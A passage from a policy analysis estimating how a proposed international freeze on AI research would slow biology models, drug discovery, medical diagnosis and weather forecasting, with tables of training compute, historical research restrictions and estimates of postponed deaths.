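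This is efficiency research, and a biology project paid for it. The collaborators included Nvidia and Liquid AI, which develops general-purpose language models. Under the MIRI draft, the DNA model would probably count as applied research, but the architecture might not. Biologists would lose a threefold speed-up on the longest sequences if officials banned the architecture. If officials allowed it, chatbot developers could use it too, and any laboratory that wanted to work on efficiency would have a reason to call the work biology.

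### Biology models and the compute cap

The cap affects biology far more than weather forecasting. The weather model GenCast trained for about five days on 32 of Google's chips, which could have performed at most about 6 × 10^21 FLOP at full speed. The next table compares several models with the draft's thresholds of 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. The figure for the smaller Evo 2 model uses the usual rule of six operations per parameter for each token, and the three largest figures are estimates that Brixi and colleagues compiled.

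| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Status of a new run this size |
|---|---|---|
| ESM2-150M | About 10^21 | No approval needed |
| GenCast | At most 6 × 10^21 | No approval needed |
| Evo 2, 7 billion parameters | 9 × 10^22 | Needs approval |
| xTrimo, a Chinese protein model | 6 × 10^23 | Needs approval |
| ESM3, the largest version | 1.07 × 10^24 | Banned unless specially authorised |
| Evo 2, 40 billion parameters | 2.25 × 10^24 | Banned unless specially authorised |

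More of the field would soon reach the limits. Epoch AI's 2024 survey already found more than a dozen biology models within a factor of ten of 10^23 FLOP, which puts them in the range that needs approval. Epoch AI later estimated that compute for the leading protein language models had grown 3.7-fold a year since 2021. Specialised models such as AlphaFold used about a tenth as much, and their compute had grown 2.2-fold a year since 2022, though the uncertainty on both rates is wide. At 2.2-fold a year, compute for these models would grow from a tenth of the cap to the cap in about three years.

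Article IV of the draft allows exceptions but doesn't entitle anyone to one. The technical body "may authorize" an exception, and either the United States or China can veto it. An exception can permit a run above the cap, and it can also create a presumption that runs between the two thresholds will get approval.

Evo 2 could reasonably qualify for an exemption. It can predict which mutations in BRCA1, a gene linked to breast cancer, are harmful, although nobody trained it specifically for that task. But it can also generate new DNA, which worries people who study biological weapons. Brixi and colleagues left viruses that infect humans and other complex organisms out of the training data, and found that the model was poor at predicting and generating human viral proteins. They caution that further training might undo this protection.

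Governments have previously been stricter with biology models than with other AI. A 2023 American executive order, since revoked, required developers to report biology models above 10^23 FLOP, a thousandth of the threshold for general models. How to classify biology models is also unsettled. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* puts ESM3 and Evo 2 in the same "general-purpose" category as the leading chatbots, and an official who did the same would have grounds to refuse an exemption. I expect well-run medical projects would eventually get an exemption, but a researcher planning a five-year grant could not count on it.

 

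Getting approval could also require a group of hospitals to show patient records to foreign inspectors when submitting its training data. The list of approved techniques covers data selection methods as well as architectures, so even Evo 2's method of giving repetitive DNA less weight might have had to be on it. The penalty for a mistake could be severe, because the draft presumes that unauthorised development beyond the limits is aimed at superintelligence.

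If the technical body refused to authorise a successor, scientists could still use the existing Evo 2 and train it further with up to 10^23 FLOP, about 4 percent of the original compute. That is enough for roughly 410 billion letters of DNA, or the length of 130 human genomes, so they could adapt the model to a new task but not rebuild it. They could also train new models the size of the smaller version. Users seem to value the larger one, since Arc Institute's *Evo 2* reports over six million requests to it on one popular platform, against over two million for the smaller. Requests are a poor guide to scientific value, though, and the smaller one might have been enough for many of those users.

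### What past restrictions did to research

Four earlier restrictions give some idea of how much legal research disappears when governments or scientists restrict related work. Two of them limited only public funding.

| Restriction | Legal form | Duration | Loss | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US stem-cell policy | Limit on federal funding | 2001–2009 | US output 35–40 percent below expectations | Between 2004 and 2007 |
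| Recombinant DNA pause | Voluntary halt to some experiments | 1974–1975 | No reliable estimate | Fast, under safety rules |
| US gain-of-function pause | Limit on federal funding | 2014–2017 | About twenty projects stopped at first | Exemptions for about half, then case-by-case review |
| Psychedelic drugs | Ban on general use, with research legal under licence | Since the late 1960s | Human studies almost ceased | Slow, from the 1990s |

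The best evidence comes from the stem-cell policy. In August 2001 President George W. Bush allowed federal money for research on human embryonic stem cells, but only on cell lines that already existed. Researchers could still legally work on new lines with other funding. In *Growing Stem Cells*, Furman, Murray and Stern (2012) counted the later papers that cited sixteen founding articles in the field. They compared these with citations to early work on RNA interference, a breakthrough of the same period that the policy did not affect, and compared American authors with authors elsewhere. American output was 35 to 40 percent lower than they expected, with most of the shortfall between 2001 and 2003.

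Researchers at elite universities recovered almost completely, and papers with foreign co-authors were less affected than purely American ones. Furman and colleagues conclude that leading institutions found other funding and that some scientists worked with partners in countries with looser rules. But staying in the field was expensive. The Scientist's *Bush and Science at Loggerheads* describes laboratories that had to raise private funds and then set up separate space with new staff and equipment. Fred Gage of the Salk Institute told the magazine that he limited work on these cells because it took resources from other projects.

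A worldwide freeze would also bind private funders and foreign partners, so researchers could not turn to either. But the stem-cell policy was aimed at the field that suffered, whereas the MIRI draft encourages applied AI. Some of the lost effort also probably went into research on adult and animal stem cells, which is why Furman and colleagues did not use that research as their main comparison.

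Supporters of a freeze can build on that last point. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, many of whom would need new work. They cite a centre founded in 1994 to keep former Soviet weapons scientists employed on peaceful projects. A similar programme could move thousands of skilled engineers into drug discovery or weather forecasting, which might make s very small or even negative. That could well happen in the first few years. But much of what these engineers know concerns very large training runs, which the cap would forbid, and newcomers would stop learning their skills.

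The recombinant DNA pause is the encouraging case. In July 1974 a group of biologists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues to stop certain experiments that spliced DNA from different organisms. Scientists meeting at Asilomar, California, agreed on safety rules the following February, and most work resumed, though the rules still prohibited some experiments, such as cloning DNA from highly dangerous pathogens. By 1978 scientists had made human insulin in bacteria. The pause shows that researchers will accept limits they help to write, but it is weak evidence about a twenty-year freeze, because it lasted about seven months and the people who stopped work decided when to start again.

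In October 2014 the American government paused funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or easier to spread. Officials at first stopped about twenty projects, including efforts to develop mice that could catch MERS, which scientists needed for testing treatments. After a review, they exempted about half. A freeze on efficiency research would probably also stop a good deal of useful work at first and later exempt some of it, with far more projects to review.

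Psychedelic research is the closest precedent in length and international reach. Psychiatrists gave LSD to tens of thousands of patients in the 1950s and 1960s. The United States put the drug in its most restrictive category in 1970, and a United Nations treaty followed in 1971. Both left research legal for licensed scientists, yet human studies had almost vanished by the end of the 1970s and returned only slowly from the 1990s. The law was only one cause, since stricter standards for drug trials and disappointing results had already weakened the field, and few companies could profit from an old molecule. Applied AI has much richer backers, including drug companies and national weather services, so a collapse on that scale is unlikely. But the case shows that research can nearly disappear even when a written exemption protects it.

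All four restrictions applied to a particular subject, while a freeze would apply to methods that many subjects share. They therefore provide evidence about avoidance and paperwork, but almost none about what happens when applied scientists have no new methods to borrow. Cryptography is a closer parallel. Scher and colleagues write that American arms-export rules held back its private development and use until 1996, but they don't estimate the resulting losses.

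### Whether useful and harmful research can be separated

The mathematician John von Neumann thought exemptions of this kind could not last. In *Can we survive technology?*, an essay for Fortune magazine, von Neumann (1955) wrote that useful and harmful techniques lie so close together that "it is never possible to separate the lions from the lambs". He expected the division between secret and open science to hold for perhaps five years, and any division between useful and harmful subjects to disappear within ten. Permanently stopping a dangerous technology would then, he argued, require stopping all technological progress. *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy, 2024) quotes the central passages of the essay.

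According to Fortune's introduction to the essay, John von Neumann's own computer, often called MANIAC, helped to build the hydrogen bomb and also advanced the study of weather. In a passage that LawSnap's *Can We Survive Technology* reproduces, he writes that the more useful a technique is, the more destabilising it can be. Efficiency research fits this description because a method that halves the cost of training helps a hospital and a secret superintelligence project equally.

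Clancy replies that von Neumann's intuitions may not hold today, and that even a few years of separation could be valuable if transformative AI is near. This is a fair defence of a short pause, but a weaker one of a twenty-year freeze. If the boundary lasts ten years at most, then in the second decade officials would either extend the ban to applied work, which moves the outcome toward the broad case, or let banned research continue under the exemption.

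Scher and colleagues are more hopeful, and some of their precedents support them. An international protocol bans lasers designed to blind people, but surgeons and telephone companies still use lasers freely. That ban works because it covers only a weapon, whereas the research article in the MIRI draft restricts the underlying technology and exempts uses of it. Nuclear secrecy is a closer precedent. The United States made most atomic information secret by default in 1946, and by 1954 Congress had to let private companies see some of it so that a civilian nuclear industry could exist.

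MIRI's expectation of negligible damage also covers only fields outside AI, and AlphaFold, GenCast and Evo 2 are all AI systems. A treaty could therefore leave ordinary chemistry and meteorology untouched, as MIRI expects, and still seriously harm the models that chemists and meteorologists use.

Exemptions can protect a lot of research even if the boundary between exempt and banned work is imperfect, and von Neumann was probably right that no boundary would stay clear for twenty years. Most work on protein data or weather observations would be of no use to someone building a superintelligence, and an inspector could see that quickly. Most of the difficult cases would involve new architectures, training methods and very large models.

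### A range for the share lost

An estimate of s can combine the two kinds of damage. Let b be the share of applied progress that would have come from newly invented general methods, and let L be the number of years for which the existing stock of methods would keep applied fields supplied. Over a freeze of T years, the average share lost for want of new methods is

d = b × (T − L) / T.

Let a be the share of the remaining progress that approvals, inspections and avoidance destroy. Then

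s = 1 − (1 − d) × (1 − a).

Better chips do not enter this calculation, because G already includes them.

Patel and Han's experiment on small language models gives a rough starting point for b. On a log scale, newer recipes account for about 35 percent of the efficiency gain they measured, and newer data for the rest. If scientific fields supply their own data and borrow recipes, b is about 0.35. Diffusion and the transformer took a few years to reach science, which suggests that L is about five years, allowing some extra time for researchers to exhaust the recipes they have borrowed.

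To estimate a, suppose that permitted research follows the stem-cell pattern, staying 40 percent below normal for three years and then recovering steadily over the next four. The loss would average 10 percent over twenty years. If research never recovered, because scientists had no other country or funder to turn to, the loss would be 40 percent. If the treaty's encouragement of applied work halved the 10 percent loss, it would be 5 percent.

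| Case, for a twenty-year freeze | b | L (years) | d | a | s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.20 | 10 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Central | 0.35 | 5 | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| High | 0.60 | 3 | 0.51 | 0.40 | 0.70 |

The last column is rounded to the nearest 0.05. In the earlier illustration, with 400,000 lives at stake through general-purpose AI and 600,000 through applied research, the total loss would be 490,000 lives in the low case, 610,000 in the central case and 820,000 in the high case.

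The basis for this range is weak. The value of b comes from language models rather than scientific ones, L comes from a couple of examples, and a comes from one American policy whose effects Furman and colleagues measured by citations rather than new treatments. The formula also weights all applied progress equally, although the large models most exposed to the cap might matter more. A collapse like the one in psychedelic research would push s above 0.9, and it could fall below 0.15 if AI engineers moved into science with ample funding.

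The share will also differ between fields. Weather models train below the monitored threshold and raise few security concerns, so the lower half of the range suits them better. Medical research that relies on large biology models belongs in the upper half. Negotiators could reduce both figures by setting approval deadlines and by using Article IV to presume approval for biology and weather projects from the first day.

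## Medicine: estimating lives and life-years forgone

A freeze would probably cause most of its deaths by slowing medical progress. The estimates here use 0.5 for s, the share of applied progress that a freeze prevents, instead of the central value of 0.35, because medicine relies partly on large biology models.

Better AI lengthens lives only through a chain of steps. Researchers find a target, usually a protein that drives a disease, design a molecule that acts on it, and test the molecule in people. A regulator then approves it, and doctors prescribe it. Faster work at one step helps patients only if the later steps can keep up.

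### How a discovery reaches patients

Developing a drug usually takes 10 to 15 years from choosing a target to approval, and testing in people takes a median of 8.3 years, according to *Diffusion Models at the Drug Discovery Frontier*, a review of AI methods for designing drugs. Phase 1 trials check safety and dosage in 20 to 100 people. Phase 2 trials look for signs that the drug works, in up to several hundred patients. Phase 3 trials compare it with a placebo or an existing treatment in 300 to 3,000 people. About 70 percent of drugs move on from Phase 1, 33 percent from Phase 2, and 25 to 30 percent from Phase 3, according to US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) figures repeated in AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*.

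Multiplying these rates gives a drug entering phase 1 about a 6 percent chance of passing all three phases. If AI raised the phase 1 rate to 88 percent and changed nothing else, the chance would rise to about 8 percent, so a quarter more drugs would succeed. Doubling the phase 2 rate would double the number that succeed. Cancer drugs have worse odds. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* cites a less than 5 percent chance of passing all three phases, which take an average of 10.8 years.

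AI can also save time before trials begin. Insilico Medicine, a Hong Kong-listed company, went from a new lung fibrosis target to a candidate drug in about 18 months, as its researchers report in *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models*. Companies put the usual time for early development at four to five years, according to a market study that IntuitionLabs' *AI Drug Discovery FDA Approvals* (2026) cites. Bringing every new drug forward by three years would help many patients, but those drugs would still need about eight years of trials.

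A drug's approval doesn't guarantee that patients get it. Demsas (2026), in *Do we need to build God to cure cancer?*, cites reporting that two-thirds of hepatitis C patients still do not get proper treatment, even though modern pills cure 95 percent of the people who take them. More intelligent AI would do little about that, because the obstacles are mostly price, insurance and missed diagnoses.

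### What AI had delivered by late 2026

As of mid-November 2026, the FDA had approved no drug that AIAIAI.FYI counts as AI-discovered, and IntuitionLabs reached the same conclusion in October. A 2024 analysis found that AI had discovered only 67 of 6,147 drugs in clinical development, or about 1 percent.

The FDA's *Novel Drug Approvals for 2026* (2026) includes lirafugratinib, a bile-duct cancer drug that Relay Therapeutics designed with the help of long computer simulations of its target protein. Whether those simulations count as AI depends somewhat on the definition. Most people would call them computational chemistry instead, but the two overlap.

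Rentosertib is the best test so far of whether AI can find both a target and a drug. Insilico's software identified the protein TNIK as a target for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a deadly scarring of the lungs, and then generated a molecule to block it. After safety tests in healthy volunteers, the company ran a phase 2a trial in 71 patients in China. *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* reports that investigators randomly assigned equal numbers of patients to a placebo or to one of three regimens (30 mg once a day, 30 mg twice a day or 60 mg once a day) for up to 12 weeks. Patients kept taking their usual medicines.

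The main measure of benefit was forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can blow out after a deep breath. It rose by an average of 98.4 mL in patients taking 60 mg once a day and fell by 20.3 mL in those on placebo. The difference is promising in a disease that normally gets steadily worse. But each group had only about 18 patients, and twelve weeks is too short to show whether the drug helps people live longer. Side effects included some liver toxicity.

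Insilico gave rentosertib to the first patient in its phase 3 trial in September 2026. The trial will compare the drug with a placebo for a year in about 320 patients at 47 Chinese centres. The main results are expected in October 2029, according to the trial registry.

Zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill from the Japanese company Takeda, is closer to approval. In two phase 3 trials, 69 to 71 percent of patients taking it had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 11 to 13 percent on placebo. When Takeda tested it against Sotyktu, an approved drug that blocks the same protein, TYK2, skin cleared completely in 35 percent of patients on zasocitinib and 14 percent on Sotyktu, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026). Pharmaphorum expects the FDA's decision in mid-March 2027. Serious adverse events occurred in 3 percent of patients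 on zasocitinib and less than 1 percent on placebo (AJMC, 2026).

Experts disagree about whether AI discovered zasocitinib. Nimbus Therapeutics and the software company Schrödinger started work on the target TYK2 around 2016, and used physics-based simulation and machine learning to assess more than 13,000 compounds. Dermatology Times quotes specialists who credit AI-assisted design with making the drug selective, but Nimbus's head of research, Peter Tummino, says "first AI-approved drug" is "not the term I would use". Machine learning seems to have helped chemists improve a molecule for a target that was already known.

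Approval of zasocitinib would barely change a count of lives saved, because psoriasis seldom kills. Even successful projects move slowly, and this one is expected to take eleven years from the start of work to the approval decision.

Other candidates have failed in familiar ways. Sumitomo and Exscientia dropped DSP-1181 after phase 1 although it appeared safe, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Small-Molecule Drug Discovery*. According to *AI in Drug Discovery*, Recursion reported limited benefit from REC-994, and BenevolentAI cut 30 percent of its staff after its lead drug disappointed. Bilodeau (2026) reported in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* that a Verge Genomics drug for the nerve disease ALS got no further than an early trial. About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials fail anyway, so a handful of failures is weak evidence about AI.

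### Success rates so far

Jayatunga and colleagues made the most widely cited count, which covers 75 compounds that came from AI-focused biotech companies and had entered trials since 2015. *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine* reports that in that count, 21 of 24 compounds succeeded in phase 1 and four of ten in phase 2.

The phase 1 rate of about 88 percent is well above the historical 40 to 65 percent used for comparison in the count, but closer to the FDA's 70 percent. With only 24 compounds, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 68 to 97 percent, so the true rate could be no better than normal. For phase 2, the interval is roughly 12 to 74 percent, which is compatible with AI doing much worse than traditional methods or twice as well.

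If both rates are accurate, *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* offers a simple explanation for them. Phase 1 mainly tests the molecule, and AI is good at designing molecules that the body tolerates. Phase 2 tests whether acting on the target helps patients, which depends on biology that nobody understands well. Selection may also inflate the phase 1 rate, since many AI companies have worked on familiar biology, where safety problems are less likely.

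Another reason these numbers are a weak guide to the future is that trial results lag behind the technology. A drug that finished phase 2 by 2023 came from software its designers were using several years earlier, before modern language models existed. The results can show that early AI drug discovery did not transform medicine, but we can't use them to predict what the systems of 2026 will do.

### AI in diagnosis

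AI can help patients sooner through diagnosis than through drug development, because hospitals can start using new software without waiting for a new drug. The strongest randomised evidence comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial of more than 100,000 women having mammograms. In the control group, two radiologists read each scan. In the other group, an AI system scored each scan for risk, and two radiologists read only the riskiest scans while one read the rest. This cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44 percent, and they found 29 percent more cancers.

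Some of the cancers that screening finds would never have caused harm, so the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings and which are often aggressive, is a better measure than the number found. The AI group had 1.55 interval cancers per thousand women instead of 1.76, the 12 percent reduction that Demsas also cites. The investigators showed that screening with AI was no worse, as they had set out to do, but the improvement was small enough to be chance. MASAI did not test whether AI reduces deaths.

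As a rough calculation, suppose 100 million women a year had AI-supported screening and the difference in interval cancers in the MASAI trial was real. They would have about 21,000 fewer interval cancers. If one in five of those cancers would have been fatal, earlier detection would save about 4,200 women a year, or 0.007 percent of all deaths worldwide. That benefit is well worth having, but a freeze would sacrifice very little of it because hospitals could keep adopting existing software.

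### Whether intelligence is the bottleneck

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, expects far larger gains. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he predicted that millions of copies of an AI smarter than Nobel laureates could compress a century of scientific progress into a decade and perhaps cut cancer deaths by 95 percent. Cancer kills almost 10 million people a year, so such a cut alone would reduce deaths worldwide by about 15 percent. The philosopher Nick Bostrom also expects superintelligence to transform medicine, and his model of when to build it allows for people of any age to have the death rates of healthy young adults.

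These forecasts are based on the premise that medicine has too few good researchers. Tens of thousands of scientists are spread across a huge number of problems, and many promising ideas go unexamined. AI could supply the equivalent of hundreds of millions of researchers, who would choose better targets, run fewer wasteful experiments and find quicker ways to tell whether a drug works.

Emilia Javorsky rejects this in the essay *How AI Can and Can't Cure Cancer*. She is a physician at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against the race to superintelligence. In an interview with the Center for Humane Technology, she argues that science already has more researchers than its laboratory space and money can support. An AI can reason from the known laws of physics, but biology has no such laws that would let it simulate a human body. The AI tools that do work in medicine are specialised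 models trained on carefully selected data for tasks such as reading mammograms or predicting whether a compound is toxic.

Emma Pierson, a computer scientist at Berkeley whom Amodei once mentored, takes a similar view in *I'd Rather Risk Cancer Than See AI Move This Fast*, published in The Atlantic. Pierson carries a mutation that gives her a one-in-four risk of breast cancer by age 40, but she would still prefer slower AI development. She argues that AI has advanced fastest in fields such as mathematics and coding, where it can practise endlessly and check its answers, whereas cancer data come from slow experiments and trials. She also thinks researchers have yet to make full use of AlphaFold, image-reading systems and chatbots.

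AlphaFold's dependence on laboratory measurements supports the argument about data. Transformer's *Why AI won't cure cancer anytime soon* points out that scientists could also check AlphaFold's predictions easily, and that no comparable collection of data exists for cancer, which is more than 200 diseases. A biopsy shows a tumour at a single moment, and measuring the contents of a cell kills it, so researchers cannot simply watch the same cells evolve. Much of the data an AI would need does not exist yet, and producing it means waiting for animals and people to age, fall ill and respond to treatment.

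Trials are the other constraint. Amodei has suggested that as AI designs better drugs, trials might take only a year. Ruxandra Teslo, in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*, replies that this confuses a trial's chance of success with its speed. For example, rat studies predict how human osteoporosis responds to drugs so well that 83.7 percent of phase 3 osteoporosis trials succeed, compared with 57.8 percent across all diseases. Yet only two candidates remain in late-stage development. To prove that a drug prevents fractures, a company has to follow 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years, at a cost of $500 million to $1 billion.

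This is strong evidence against one-year trials for slow diseases, but it doesn't show that medical progress must be slow. A ten-year trial delays each drug by ten years without limiting how many drugs can be tested at the same time. If AI found a treatment in 2030 that humans would otherwise have found in 2080, patients could have it around 2040. The supply of money and willing patients limits the number of trials. Better drugs would attract more of both, although the osteoporosis case shows that high odds of success are not always enough.

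Javorsky's claim that drug approvals have stayed flat while knowledge has exploded is also too strong. The FDA approved 46 novel drugs between January and early October 2026, against about 24 a year in the 2000s. She also compares more than $540 billion for AI in 2026 with $7.2 billion for America's National Cancer Institute. That gap reflects where investors expect profits, and a freeze would not necessarily move the money into cancer research, since investors could put it into anything else.

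The evidence favours Javorsky and Pierson about the next ten years. Most drugs that could win approval by the mid-2030s are already in trials or close to them, and better AI can do little to shorten the wait. Over twenty or thirty years, Amodei's case becomes much stronger, because drugs that AI finds in the early 2030s would have time to reach patients. Those are the drugs that a decades-long freeze would affect.

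Both sides want faster trials. Amodei asks regulators to prepare for drugs that work unusually well. Teslo wants more early human trials and more use of surrogate endpoints, which are measurements, such as bone density, that predict the outcome patients care about. Researchers needed 12 years to get bone density accepted for osteoporosis trials, mainly because companies held the data separately and nobody had much incentive to pay for the work. Governments could fix problems like that during a freeze, and the gains might offset part of the loss. But faster trials would also bring AI's discoveries to patients sooner if there were no freeze, so more lives would be lost to the freeze while it lasted.

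Fear of misuse can restrict medical AI even without a freeze. To prevent work on biological weapons, Anthropic at first stopped its Fable 5 model from answering most basic biology questions. The Atlantic notes that this made the model less useful for cancer research than its weaker predecessors. The no-freeze baseline should include such restrictions.

### Counting postponed deaths

About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year. An average cut of 1 percent would postpone 620,000 deaths a year, or about 12 million over twenty years. This estimate is slightly low because annual deaths will rise as the world's population grows and ages.

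The average cut depends on how much AI would help and how long the help takes to arrive. Let g be the percentage of annual deaths that each extra year of AI progress would eventually postpone, and let D be the delay in years before patients benefit. In year t of a freeze that stops all AI progress, deaths are higher than in the baseline by g × (t − D) percent once t exceeds D. Over a freeze of T years, the average cut forgone is

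g × (T − D)² / (2T).

If g is 0.5 and patients wait ten years, the average over a twenty-year freeze is 0.5 × 10² / 40 = 1.25 percent, or 15.5 million deaths. Without the delay, the average would be 5 percent, or 62 million deaths. The delay therefore removes three-quarters of the loss from the freeze years.

Most of that loss comes after the freeze. If AI then progresses at three times its normal speed, the earlier catch-up calculation gives a total of 300 lag-years, where one lag-year means being one year behind for one calendar year. At 0.5 percent of annual deaths per lag-year, the total is 150 percent of one year's deaths, or 93 million. Patients feel the effects of the lag ten years later, so only a sixth of these deaths fall within the twenty years of the freeze. If AI progressed at twice its normal speed after the freeze, the total would be 124 million.

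Nobody has measured g. For comparison, death rates at a given age have fallen worldwide by about 1.5 percent a year since 1950, because of rising incomes and better public health as well as new medicines. A value of 0.5 means AI progress would add a third to that pace. The dispute about bottlenecks is a reason to also consider a lower and a higher value, and it affects how much of the benefit would come from general-purpose AI rather than applied research.

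| View of AI in medicine | g (percent) | Delay (years) | Share of benefit from general-purpose AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottlenecks hold | 0.1 | 12 | 10 percent |
| Middle | 0.5 | 10 | 40 percent |
| Rapid progress | 3 | 5 | 90 percent |

The first row follows Javorsky, who expects most gains to come from specialised tools. The last row follows Amodei, who expects them from a very capable general system, although g = 3 is well short of compressing a century into a decade. The middle row keeps the 40/60 split from the earlier illustrations. All these numbers are assumptions, and readers who disagree can substitute their own.

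When s is 0.5, the spillover case loses the share from general-purpose AI plus half of the rest. The next table gives the results in millions of postponed deaths, assuming recovery at three times the normal speed.

| View | Period | Narrow | Spillover | Broad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottlenecks hold | During the freeze | 0.2 | 1.1 | 2.0 |
| Bottlenecks hold | Including recovery | 1.9 | 10 | 19 |
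| Middle | During the freeze | 6.2 | 11 | 16 |
| Middle | Including recovery | 37 | 65 | 93 |
| Rapid progress | During the freeze | 190 | 200 | 210 |
| Rapid progress | Including recovery | 500 | 530 | 560 |

The estimated loss depends far more on the view of medicine than on the case. Moving from the first view to the last multiplies the broad loss by 30, or by about 100 if only the freeze years are counted. The exemption for applied research matters most on Javorsky's view. If fully respected, it would make the loss 90% smaller than under a freeze that stopped all progress, compared with only about 10% smaller on Amodei's view.

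The evidence from trials so far fits the first two views better than the third. The third also depends on roughly the kind of AI that a freeze is meant to prevent. Its estimate of 500 million or more postponed deaths applies only if that AI turns out to be safe, so any calculation that includes those deaths should also account for the possibility that it won't be.

With faster trials, more of the loss would fall during the freeze. If reforms cut the delay in the middle view from ten years to five, the broad loss during the freeze would rise from 16 million to 35 million. The total including recovery would stay at 93 million, because patients would go without the same treatments for the same length of time.

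### Life-years and money

Medicine only postpones deaths, so the number of years gained matters. In countries with long life expectancy, a person whose death is postponed would live about ten more years on average. The figure is higher where many children die. At ten years each, a 1 percent cut in deaths over twenty years yields about 124 million life-years, and the 65 million deaths in the middle view's spillover case represent 650 million.

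Two well-known studies put a money value on longer life. *The Value of Health and Longevity* (Murphy and Topel, 2006) calculated what Americans would be willing to pay for lower death rates, and found that a permanent 1 percent reduction in cancer deaths would be worth about $500 billion. *The Economic Value of Targeting Aging* (Scott, Ellison and Sinclair, 2021) used a similar method and valued one extra year of life expectancy from slower ageing at $38 trillion for the United States.

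Murphy and Topel value a 1 percent reduction in cancer deaths at $500 billion. If that reduction arrived twenty years late, its present value at a 3 percent discount rate would fall to about $277 billion, so the delay would cost Americans about $223 billion. This estimate ignores growth in population and income, which would make the later benefit larger and the cost of delay smaller.

Dividing the $38 trillion by about 330 million Americans values each person's extra year at roughly $115,000. World income per person is about a sixth of the American level, so if the value of health rises in proportion to income, a life-year is worth about $20,000 on average worldwide. The 650 million life-years would then be worth $13 trillion, or $75 trillion at the American value. Most of the loss comes decades from now, so the $13 trillion has a present value of about $6 trillion at a 3 percent discount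 rate.

Both prices are probably too low for lives saved soon. Slower ageing gives most people their extra year far in the future, and the value per year already reflects that wait, so discounting again counts part of the wait twice. But slower ageing also makes people healthier while they are alive, which a drug that only postpones death might not do, so a year gained from such a drug may be worth less.

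Counting deaths leaves out illnesses that make people miserable without killing them. Zasocitinib would add almost nothing to any row of the table, yet it might clear the skin of many thousands of people. A fuller estimate would use quality-adjusted life-years, which count a year in poor health as less than a full year. If AI raised a psoriasis patient's quality of life from 0.8 to 0.9 for twenty years, that patient would gain two quality-adjusted life-years. The same improvement for ten million people would add 20 million, as many as postponing two million deaths by ten healthy years each.

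## Weather forecasting and climate modelling: estimating the loss

Weather services can switch to a better model within months, so a freeze would affect forecasts sooner than it would affect medicine. The loss would probably also be much smaller, because the leading systems are small compared with chatbots and anyone can download several of them.

### How a learned forecast works

A conventional weather model simulates physics. It divides the atmosphere into a grid, and a supercomputer solves equations for the movement of air, heat and moisture in each cell, a few minutes of weather at a time. To build a learned model, engineers train a neural network on decades of past weather until it can predict the next state of the atmosphere from the present one. Masiwal, Aitken and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-oriented benchmarking to transform AI weather forecast access*, write the rule as

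x(t + Δt) = N(x(t), b(t), θ),

where x is the state of the atmosphere, b covers outside influences such as sea temperature, N is the network and θ its parameters. The step Δt is usually six hours. The network then takes its own output as the next input, so sixty steps give a fifteen-day forecast.

Those sixty steps replace thousands of short ones and consist of the kind of arithmetic that AI chips do fastest. Part of the saving comes from a coarser grid. The learned ensemble at the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) uses a grid of about 30 km, while the centre's physics model uses a 9 km grid and so has to simulate about eleven times as many columns of air.

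Early learned models produced blurred forecasts. If a storm might pass either north or south, a network trained to minimise average squared error does best by predicting a weak average of the two. GenCast's diffusion method avoids this but runs the network many times for each forecast step. *AIFS ENS becomes operational* (Lang and Magnusson, 2025) describes how ECMWF avoids it with one run per step, by adding noise inside the network and training it with a score that rewards a realistic spread of outcomes.

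Learned weather models still depend on physics-based ones. Most are trained on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics model, and most take their starting conditions from a physics-based system. ECMWF's *Adapting the AIFS for 50r1* explains that when the centre prepared an upgrade to its physics-based system for May 2026, its learned models did worse with the new starting conditions, and engineers had to change how they trained the next version. If a freeze stopped all retraining, forecasts from learned models could therefore get worse over time.

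### Accuracy and running costs in 2026

ECMWF began issuing forecasts from its machine learning system, AIFS, in 2025. According to ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback* (2026), AIFS's errors are 5 to 15 percent lower than the physics model's for most variables in the medium range (several days to two weeks ahead). ECMWF researchers have also trained AIFS to forecast ocean waves. *Representing the Surface Ocean in ECMWF's data-driven forecasting system AIFS* (2026) reports a reduction of about 10 percent in wave-height error, equivalent to roughly one extra day of warning.

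The next table adds figures from ECMWF, Google, Microsoft's *Aurora 1.5* and insideHPC's *NOAA Deploys AI-Driven Global Weather Models* (2025), which covers the American weather agency. GenCast's running cost comes from Masiwal and colleagues.

| System | Accuracy | Running cost |
|---|---|---|
| AIFS ENS (ECMWF) | Up to 25 percent better than ECMWF's physics ensemble | Over 10 times faster, with about 1,000 times less energy |
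| AIGFS (NOAA) | Better than NOAA's physics model for many large-scale features | 0.3 percent of the physics model's computing |
| GenCast (Google) | Beat ECMWF's physics ensemble on over 96 percent of targets | About 100 times other learned models |
| WeatherNext 2 (Google) | 10 to 20 percent better than GenCast | 8 times faster than GenCast |
| Aurora 1.5 (Microsoft) | Beat ECMWF's physics ensemble on 88.9 percent of targets | No comparable figure |

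A NOAA scientist told TechSpot that the energy savings leave out training, but for weather models that omission is minor. If each of GenCast's 32 chips drew half a kilowatt, its five-day training run used about 1.9 megawatt-hours, or the electricity an American household uses in two months. Failed experiments would add to that.

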